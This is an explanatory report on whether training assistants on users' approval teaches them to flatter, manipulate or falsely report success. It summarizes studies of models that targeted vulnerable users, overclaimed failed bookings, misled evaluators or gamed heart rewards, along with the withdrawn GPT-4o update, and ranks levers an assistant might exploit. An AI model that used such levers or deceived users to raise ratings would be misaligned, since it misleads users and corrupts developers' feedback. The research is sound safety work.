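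### When reassurance is true

Some users worry too much about their reliance, and reassuring them corrects a mistake. Suppose a different user asks the assistant for one formula a month, makes their own decisions and doesn't want to learn spreadsheets. They have read that AI makes people helpless, so they judge themselves by a standard (S) of 4 when an informed standard would be 3. With a remembered value of 3, they give a rating of 2. If the assistant explains why this kind of use is fine, S falls to 3 and the rating rises to 3, which is accurate.

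Losing a skill isn't always a reason to worry either. Sharma and colleagues count it as disempowering only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. Their example of a loss that isn't disempowering is the ability to navigate by the stars, for people who have GPS. The first user's Sunday budget is different if the couple decided what mattered to them by talking it over.

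Stigma can also be real. Some of the teenagers on Reddit hid their use because they expected others to judge them, and shame can stop people from getting help that works. A person whose illness makes planning difficult may need an assistant every day, as others need a diary or a carer. It is kind and true for the assistant to tell them this is nothing to be ashamed of, provided it doesn't also tell them to ignore anyone who is concerned.

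For someone in acute crisis, Sharma and colleagues put immediate safety ahead of concerns about empowerment. Questions about how often the person uses the assistant can wait until they have received urgent help.

Reassurance is most useful when the assistant gives its reasons. It could tell the user who asks for help with formulas each month, "From what you've described, you make the decisions and could manage without me, so I don't see a problem." If the user knows that part of this is wrong, they can disregard the conclusion. The user who asks about their budget every day has no evidence yet that they could manage without the assistant, so it could suggest that they plan next month with their partner, without its help, and see which parts are hard.

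## Has training on users' approval already produced behaviour of this kind?

Training on approval seems to have made models flatter or mislead people in several experiments and one public release of ChatGPT. In these cases, though, the approval mostly came within minutes of the reply, whereas the spreadsheet user gives a verdict a week after the session.

### How approval becomes a reward

Many developers start with paid raters, who read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a preference model, which gives each reply a score r. A common formula turns the scores of replies A and B into a prediction:

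probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a glowing summary scores one point higher than a plain one, the formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 73% of the time. Training an assistant on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Users give developers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free. Each rating covers a single reply, usually with no second reply for comparison. A developer could also reward an assistant when users return the next day or rate it well in a later survey.

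| Signal | What the person judges | Does it look back on a whole session? |
|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | Usually two replies to one prompt | Rarely |
| Thumbs up or down | One reply | Not by design, though earlier messages can affect the click |
| Return visit | Nothing explicitly | Indirectly, through what the user remembers |
| Survey a week later | The session or a period of use | Yes |

Only the survey directly measures how users judge the assistant afterwards, since people may also return out of habit or because they have a new problem.

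### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users' ratings. They write that two makers of companion chatbots, Chai Research and Replika, are publicly known to train on some form of user feedback.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta. They used other language models to simulate users and rate the replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations with the updated model. They did this in four settings.

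| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | An answer to a politically loaded question | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

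The model reliably learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The booking setting is the closest to the spreadsheet session. The simulated users couldn't see that the tool had failed and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned an error, so it learned to overclaim. Sometimes it tried to avoid the problem instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

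At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they reran the therapy setting with users who mostly rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

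Training on users' approval would favour a model that adapts its advice to what each user will approve of. Suppose that 98 users in 100 approve of a reply only if it advises against a harmful plan, and the other two approve only if it encourages the plan. A model that advises everyone against the plan pleases 98 users, while one that can tell the two groups apart pleases all 100. The approval rate rises by only two points, so a developer watching the average might not notice that two users are getting dangerous advice.

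In their experiment, Williams and colleagues originally described the vulnerable users in ways that hinted they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model still singled out these users after the researchers removed those hints, so it could use other differences between users. A real assistant that remembers past conversations would have plenty of information about such differences.

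Safeguards helped less than the researchers had expected. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often reduced the bad behaviour, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to steer users away from booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found no change in the trained models. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

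Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected harmful behaviour and designed the simulated users to reward it. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic, because users who took the harmful step had a good experience. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. People gave potentially disempowering conversations with Claude more approval than average, which is some evidence that real users do reward such replies.

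Williams and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment involved no real people. They argued that a study with human evaluators, published at about the same time, made their results more credible. Other researchers have since questioned that study.

### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. In one version of the question task, the reward came from a general preference model trained on public comparisons of chatbots. In another, it came from a preference model trained for this task. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests of each program, because the researchers had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

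They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Questions, general preference model | Questions, task-specific preference model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
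| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose. Each question had two possible answers, so the evaluators' error rate of 58.5% was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. After training, the model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

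In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the model had been trained without much of the information it needed. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model saw fewer than 500. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The preference models never saw the passages. The answering model therefore often had no way to learn to answer correctly, but it was still rewarded for plausible arguments.

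Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference model, but used a newer model, supplied the full passages and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but, unlike in the original setup, didn't fall as the reward rose. The shortened passages therefore don't fully explain the original pattern, which seems to have depended partly on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it.

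This replication covers only one of the three training setups, and the critics didn't repeat the human evaluations. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect on programs.

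In a reply printed there, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic because human raters with little time can't check long documents either, and smaller companies may also have to shorten texts. This argument is fair for the raters but weaker for the model, because a developer who wants correct answers has little reason to train a model on questions it can't answer.

The evaluators' mistakes were real, but they no longer show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The experiment still suggests what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and its raters can't check its answer. Raters who couldn't check the work may also have contributed to coding agents' false reports.

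Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general danger, and Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users. They distinguish training on paid raters' judgments from training on users' own feedback, which they say has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. Williams and colleagues give one reason why users may be easier to exploit: a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its reply, but users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation.

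### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

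An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering reply earns the higher reward when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w

which is true if w is above one third. Raising the weight from 30% to 35% would make flattery the better-rewarded reply, even though the main signal still counts for more.

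Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

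The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave more detail about the tests in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions, and one, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

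HH then went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" by the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the article, the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI, however, says that the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. By both accounts, OpenAI released the update despite doubts from people who had tried it.

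After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might help, because users who enjoy flattery at first may later regret acting on it. But if the employees' accounts are right, HH also did better on daily returns, which measure more than the reaction to one reply. Measuring satisfaction later may therefore not be enough if users still don't know that the assistant misled them.

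The episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a test of each change alone. Still, users of a real product gave higher ratings to a version that OpenAI withdrew within days, and they returned to it more often.

### Rating advice after seeing the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after people have seen the consequences of the advice. The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation because a language model simulates those consequences, so people don't have to wait for them.

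They mainly tested an online shop, along with restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses. In the shop, a simulated customer chose among three products and might need, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer had found out whether the purchase met the requirement.

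Liang and colleagues also scored how well the customer had actually done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when an $800 television would have met the requirement scored 0.8.

With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training while their results got worse, until the average score was negative. The chatbot learned to make false claims, such as saying that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and results improved together.

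The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 real people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Trained on | Rating before outcome (1–5) | Rating after outcome (1–5) | Customer's score | Regret rate |
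|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer looking only at the immediate ratings would have slightly preferred the chatbot that misled people. Its rating fell by 1.09 points once participants knew the outcome. Most of that drop is probably because the immediate rating was inflated, though some of it may be annoyance at a bad purchase.

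The shopping task suited the method because each scenario had one clear requirement, and participants learned at once whether the product met it. They also chose from a few fixed questions and read prewritten replies. Advice about careers or relationships can't be checked as quickly, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations would need richer simulations.

### Why waiting isn't the same as hindsight

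Liang and colleagues explain their result by comparing two ways of valuing advice. Before the outcome, a person can rate the advice only by what they expect to happen. If b(s) is how likely they consider each outcome s, and U(s) is how good that outcome would be for them, the expected value is

value in foresight = Σ b(s) U(s)

The assistant can raise this value by changing b, for instance with a false claim. In hindsight, outcomes have probabilities P(s) that don't depend on what the assistant made the person believe:

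value in hindsight = Σ P(s) U(s)

Suppose the budget user would rate the session 5 if all three faults were fixed and 3 if only the total was. If a glowing summary leaves them 80% confident that everything is fixed, their expected rating is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6. Once they check the insurance row and the savings column and find both still wrong, their rating is 3 regardless of the summary, so the false claim no longer raises it.

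An imperfect simulation can still have this effect. It may wrongly predict how a television will perform, but as long as it doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, the chatbot can't improve its rating by making false ones. A developer who gave the simulator the whole conversation and asked it to predict what happened next could lose this protection, because the simulator might also treat the chatbot's claims as true.

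A survey sent a week later provides hindsight only if the user has seen the outcome by then. If they haven't opened the budget, they still depend on what the assistant told them. The assistant could also misreport the outcome, for example by starting the next session with "Your budget has been running smoothly since we fixed it."

Hindsight corrects people's beliefs about the outcome, but not necessarily the standard they use to judge it. In the formulas above, U stays the same whatever the assistant does. But if the assistant has persuaded a user that daily reliance is normal, the user may know exactly how they spent the month and still judge it too generously. In the endorsement formula, seeing the outcome corrects V but may leave S and P unchanged. Liang's raters still remembered the conversation when they gave their second rating, so hindsight doesn't remove every influence the chatbot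 had on them.

### From immediate approval to delayed verdicts

These experiments and the GPT-4o update support the claim that training on immediate approval can teach a model to flatter users or falsely report success. Researchers did not reward a model in any of these cases for judgments that users gave days later. They also did not check whether a model had learned to create needless work, collect early praise or defend users' reliance on it in order to improve such judgments.

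Williams and colleagues also tried training over longer conversations, of up to ten steps. The training was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with training over one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. Ten steps is still much shorter than a 50-minute session followed by a week of waiting.

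In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example closer to effort justification. A system that recommends videos could lead people into a long series, and they might keep watching because of the time they had already spent. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system may never act on an incentive, for example because it had too little data or training to learn how.

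The therapy setting is the closest match for reassurance. The model trained in it learned to tell vulnerable users that their harmful wishes were fine, which is similar to telling a dependent user that their reliance is healthy. The experiment shows how training could produce such reassurance, but because the simulated users approved immediately, it doesn't show whether the reassurance would still raise a user's rating a month later.

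## Which of these effects could a trained assistant discover?

Suppose a developer asks users "Are you glad you used it?" a week after each session and rewards the assistant according to their answers. Using any psychological effect that made those answers more favorable would raise the reward, but the assistant might never discover the effect during training.

### Four conditions

Training is likely to make a lever more common if:

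1. the model already uses it sometimes, because training can only reinforce what the model tries;
2. the reward changes when the lever works, which won't happen if the survey asks about something the lever doesn't affect;
3. the effect is large enough to show through all the other reasons why ratings vary; and
4. the lever costs little in rewards that arrive sooner, such as a thumbs-up.

The model doesn't need to want approval or know any psychology to discover such an effect. If it ends one in 20 spreadsheet sessions with a glowing account of the session, and those sessions get slightly better ratings, each round of training makes glowing accounts more common and so gives the next round more of them to reinforce.

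### How Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye"

Users of Meta's chatbot can add a heart to a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of Meta's Llama model on scores for helpfulness and safety, and gave predicted hearts a different weight in each.

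| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row, mostly when the user's messages were unclear.

All four conditions held here. The model already wrote "bye" sometimes, and messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Users gave hearts immediately, so there was no week of noise between the message and the reaction. The reward didn't discourage unnecessary farewells, because the researchers scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which should still allow a goodbye when the user wants to stop.

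However, people often add a heart as they leave, so "bye" may have marked the end of a pleasant conversation rather than prompted the heart. The reward model couldn't distinguish the two. Training can make a habit more common even if it only accompanies approval. The 28% rise doesn't show whether "bye" prompted the hearts, because the trained versions were also more cheerful throughout.

### How many ratings would it take?

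A later survey is a noisier signal than a heart. The figures below are an illustration of how much data a developer would need to tell two behaviours apart, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold:

ratings per behaviour ≈ 15.7 × (SD / effect)²

SD is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the ratings. The effect is how much the behaviour changes the average rating. Suppose only 2% of sessions lead to a completed survey.

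| Effect (points) | SD (points) | Ratings per behaviour | Sessions per behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 210 | 10,500 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1,900 | 95,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3,500 | 180,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 14,100 | 710,000 |

The last two rows show how a week's delay could increase the number of ratings the developer needs. During the week, users forget parts of the session, change mood and discover faults, which might raise the spread from 1.1 to 1.5. If the effect also fades by half, the developer needs more than seven times as many ratings as before.

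Rare behaviour is even harder to assess. If the assistant writes a glowing account in only one session in 20, detecting an effect of 0.1 with the smaller spread takes about 20,000 ratings in total, which would require a million sessions. A small company would not have that many, but ChatGPT, with roughly 800 million weekly users, has a million conversations in well under an hour.

A researcher needs numbers like these to be confident that an effect is real, but training shifts the model slightly towards whatever scored better in each batch of ratings, whether or not the difference is reliable. Over many batches, random errors tend to cancel out, while the shifts caused by a real difference add up. With an effect of 0.1, a spread of 1.1 and only 100 ratings of each behaviour, the behaviour with the higher true rating would have the higher average about 74% of the time. The other 26% of the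 time, training would shift the model the wrong way, so the model can also pick up useless habits for a while.

Meta's experiment shows that training can use a signal that is hard to measure. Even with a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 19%. The reward model had still learned from 100,000 hearts what users tend to like, and it could score replies that no user ever saw.

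An assistant may still not learn to use an effect if the gain is very small. Developers often penalise a model for drifting far from its original behaviour, as Han and colleagues did, and a gain of a few hundredths of a point may not outweigh the penalty. The researchers also caution that long-term signals, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict from a reply.

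A developer who wants better long-term results may train on an immediate signal that seems to predict them. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a signal partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. Training on such a signal reinforces behavior that uses one of these psychological effects only if users approve of it immediately, regardless of how it changes their later judgments.

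### The levers compared

The table applies the four conditions to each effect. Its entries are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections, because nobody appears to have trained an assistant on users' later judgments and recorded which effects it learned to use.

| Lever | Does the model already do it? | Would a later survey pick it up? | Effect compared with noise | Cost in earlier rewards |
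|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing closing summary | Often | Yes, if the user hasn't found the faults | Perhaps the largest, but negative if discovered | None |
| Warm goodbye | Often | Yes, though it may fade | Small | None |
| Reassurance about reliance | When users ask | Yes, if the survey asks about reliance | Unknown, but could last for months | None |
| Asking for praise, or quoting it | Asks sometimes, quotes rarely | Probably | Small | Slight |
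| Needless work | Sometimes, by accident | Doubtful | Small, possibly negative | High |
| Reminding users of their choice | Rarely | Doubtful | Close to zero | Slight |

Closing summaries and warm goodbyes look easiest for a trained assistant to discover. Most long sessions end with a closing message, and the wording varies enough for training to compare styles. These messages also please users immediately, so both a thumbs-up and a later survey would reward them. If the survey appears as soon as the conversation closes, users answer it with the last message still on the screen.

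An assistant is less likely to learn to overclaim in its summaries if users check the work. The budget user will probably find the wrong savings figure within a week, so training on a delayed survey could teach the assistant to stop overclaiming about spreadsheets. It might still overclaim about contracts that nobody opens. Williams and colleagues found that a model could learn which simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, and a model might similarly learn which jobs people check.

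It is unclear how much a pleasant goodbye raises ratings. The guess in the section on endings was 0.2 points, which would take about 475 ratings to detect, but the experiments with sweets found no effect of a pleasant last event. The Tartan chatbot's users gave higher ratings after its goodbye script, but they were not randomly assigned to it.

Few users ask whether they depend on the assistant too much, so training includes few examples of reassurance about reliance. But an assistant with a general habit of telling people what they hope to hear would reassure these users too, even if the question never came up in training. Training on immediate approval is more likely to teach that habit than training on a monthly survey, because the survey may show the effect dozens of sessions after the reassuring remark, when training has little chance of linking the two.

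An assistant could plausibly learn to ask for praise, because assistants already ask questions like "Did that help?" To inflate later judgments this way, though, it would have to learn to ask only after a success. Early rewards may also discourage asking. Both of Meta's versions trained on hearts ended their replies with a question about half as often as the version that wasn't. Those questions were often general offers of further help, so the drop is only indirect evidence about requests for praise.

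Effort justification looks much harder to discover because users dislike needless work straight away. In the invented example of ten pointless questions, the later gain was only 0.1 points. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,900 ratings of each behaviour, and more if the week's delay adds noise, whereas a single thumbs-down during the questions immediately counts against asking them. This protection lasts only while the developer keeps rewarding what users feel during the session.

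The effects of dissonance are probably the hardest to discover, partly because they may be tiny or nonexistent. In the replication in 39 laboratories, the upper end of the confidence interval for the effect of reminding students of their freedom to choose was only d = 0.04, and detecting even an effect of that size would take about 9,800 ratings per behaviour. The effect of asking users to explain why their choice was right should be easier to detect, since it is roughly estimated at 0.23 points, which would take only about 360 ratings per behaviour. But assistants rarely ask this, and users might find the request odd when they want help with a task such as fixing a spreadsheet.

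This order is least certain in the middle. If reassurance has no lasting effect on the standard people use, asking for praise should rank above reassurance.

### Habits that come from elsewhere

An assistant can also learn to use one of these effects without being rewarded for it. Carroll and colleagues note that language models trained on internet text seem to learn both persuasive and manipulative behaviour by imitation. Human writing includes coaches who end a session by telling clients how far they have come, and sales scripts that open with a small request. A model may reproduce these habits from the beginning, and later training can then reinforce them.

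Developers can spread levers by choosing between finished versions of a model. An A/B test compares all the habits of one version with all those of another, so it can favor a version without identifying which remarks raised its ratings. Suppose a version has ten levers that each add 0.03 points. Detecting any one of them would take about 21,000 ratings per version, but detecting their combined effect of 0.3 points would take only about 210. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew partly because the update did well in tests of this kind.

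Han and colleagues also recommend using predicted hearts, alongside other checks, to decide whether a new model is ready for release. Across ten versions of the chatbot that they hadn't trained directly on hearts, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the hearts users gave. Such a check could favour models with warm endings even if no one had rewarded those endings in training.

The third possibility is that a capable model works out how to raise its score. A model that has information about the survey, and was trained on text about effort justification, could come up with the tactic of asking ten needless questions without having tried it. The order in the table would then be a poor guide, because the model wouldn't have to find each tactic by chance.

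### What a model does with a hidden aim

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about what a capable model does when it has an aim. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side, while a comparison group read similarly one-sided information on cards.

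The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics with about half of the people who talked to it. For the other half, they gave it the same kind of hidden aim but didn't ask for tactics, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Another language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and pressure to do what others do.

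The model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had an aim but no such instruction. Having an aim was therefore enough to produce some manipulation.

The extra tactics often made no detectable difference. In the policy experiments, people who talked to either version were more likely to change their minds than those who read the cards, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. Outside those experiments, the version told to manipulate did better on some measures. More people who already leaned towards its preferred investment became surer of it, and more people switched to its preferred supplement.

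Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while casting doubt on the participant's surroundings and disparaging other groups correlated with more. This doesn't establish cause, since the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. The correlations still suggest that a model reasoning about how to please users could choose tactics that don't work.

The study doesn't show that a model would try to raise its own ratings, because the researchers gave the model its aim. They also measured beliefs and actions, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus, rather than whether people were later glad they had used the model. Most of the eight tactics don't rely on the kind of effect discussed here, although "Everyone runs their budget past an assistant now" is a mild form of social pressure.

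Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system is probably planning if it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over a person. A developer could test for this kind of planning by telling the model before each spreadsheet session whether a survey will follow. If glowing summaries appear mainly before surveys, the model is probably taking the survey into account. If they appear equally often when no survey will follow, they are more likely a fixed habit from training.

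### Users who aren't real

Waiting a week for people to answer a survey slows training, so a developer might train on simulated users instead, as Williams and colleagues did. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that a system trained this way can adapt too closely to the quirks of its simulated environment and then fail outside it.

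*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these quirks by having the same customer-service agent deal with 451 people playing airline or shop customers and with 31 simulated customers. Real people were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely showed anger.

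Simulators also rated the agent generously. When GPT-5.1 judged the same conversations as the human customers, its average score for willingness to use the agent again, which is close to endorsement, was 0.83 points higher on a scale with at most five options. Yet it was slightly less likely than people to judge the task successful, so its higher scores didn't simply reflect a judgment that the agent had done well.

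Training with polite simulated users could change which of these effects an assistant discovers. It is hard for an assistant to learn to ask needless questions from real people, because the questions annoy them, but a simulated user who never gets annoyed won't penalize it for asking. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), which compares simulators with real purchase outcomes, reports a related failure. The simulators couldn't represent declining willingness in the particular people whose willingness did decline.

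*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that tests with simulated users overestimated an agent's success with Americans on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest ones. Developers therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score.

A trained assistant may be particularly likely to discover the effect of positive endings. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten collections of counselling conversations, some real and some wholly or partly written by language models. In SimPsyDial, a simulated collection, conversations stop when the counsellor uses a phrase from a list of farewells, or after 50 turns. The client's mood was positive at the end of 84.2% of these conversations, compared with 67.3% of real chats with crowd workers trained in emotional support. In another collection, where a single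 model wrote both sides, most of the improvement in mood came near the end.

Simulated clients also responded less than real ones to what the counsellor had just done. Gong and colleagues measured how much the counsellor's approach, such as asking a question or offering reassurance, helped to predict the client's next emotional state at the same stage of a conversation. The approach provided 0.039 bits in the real chats but only 0.007 in conversations written by GPT-4o. Explicit instructions to make the client respond to the counsellor raised this only to 0.013.

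An assistant trained on such simulated clients could get credit for an improvement in mood that it did nothing to cause. Suppose a simulated user who wants help with a budget always cheers up when the assistant writes "Before we finish", because the simulation tends towards a happy ending. Training would reward the assistant for writing this early and often. The assistant would then have learned a habit that pleases only simulated users, since a real user whose insurance figure was still wrong would feel no better.

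No one has shown that this happens in training, and not all simulated clients recover. In two of the collections that Gong and colleagues generated by having one model talk to another, only 7.2% and 19.5% of conversations ended positively. Simulation can also distort a model's behaviour during a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

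Better simulators may reduce these problems. One approach is to train them on messages from real users, but the four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested were no closer to human behaviour than the best general models. Even an accurate simulator would not show whether the user benefits. *MIMESIS* (2026), which describes a method for training assistants with simulated users, cautions that higher rewards do not guarantee benefit, particularly in persuasion tasks.

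Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators and then having real people complete a smaller set of tasks. To detect effects on later judgments, the developer would have to question those people again after a week and check what the assistant had actually done for them.
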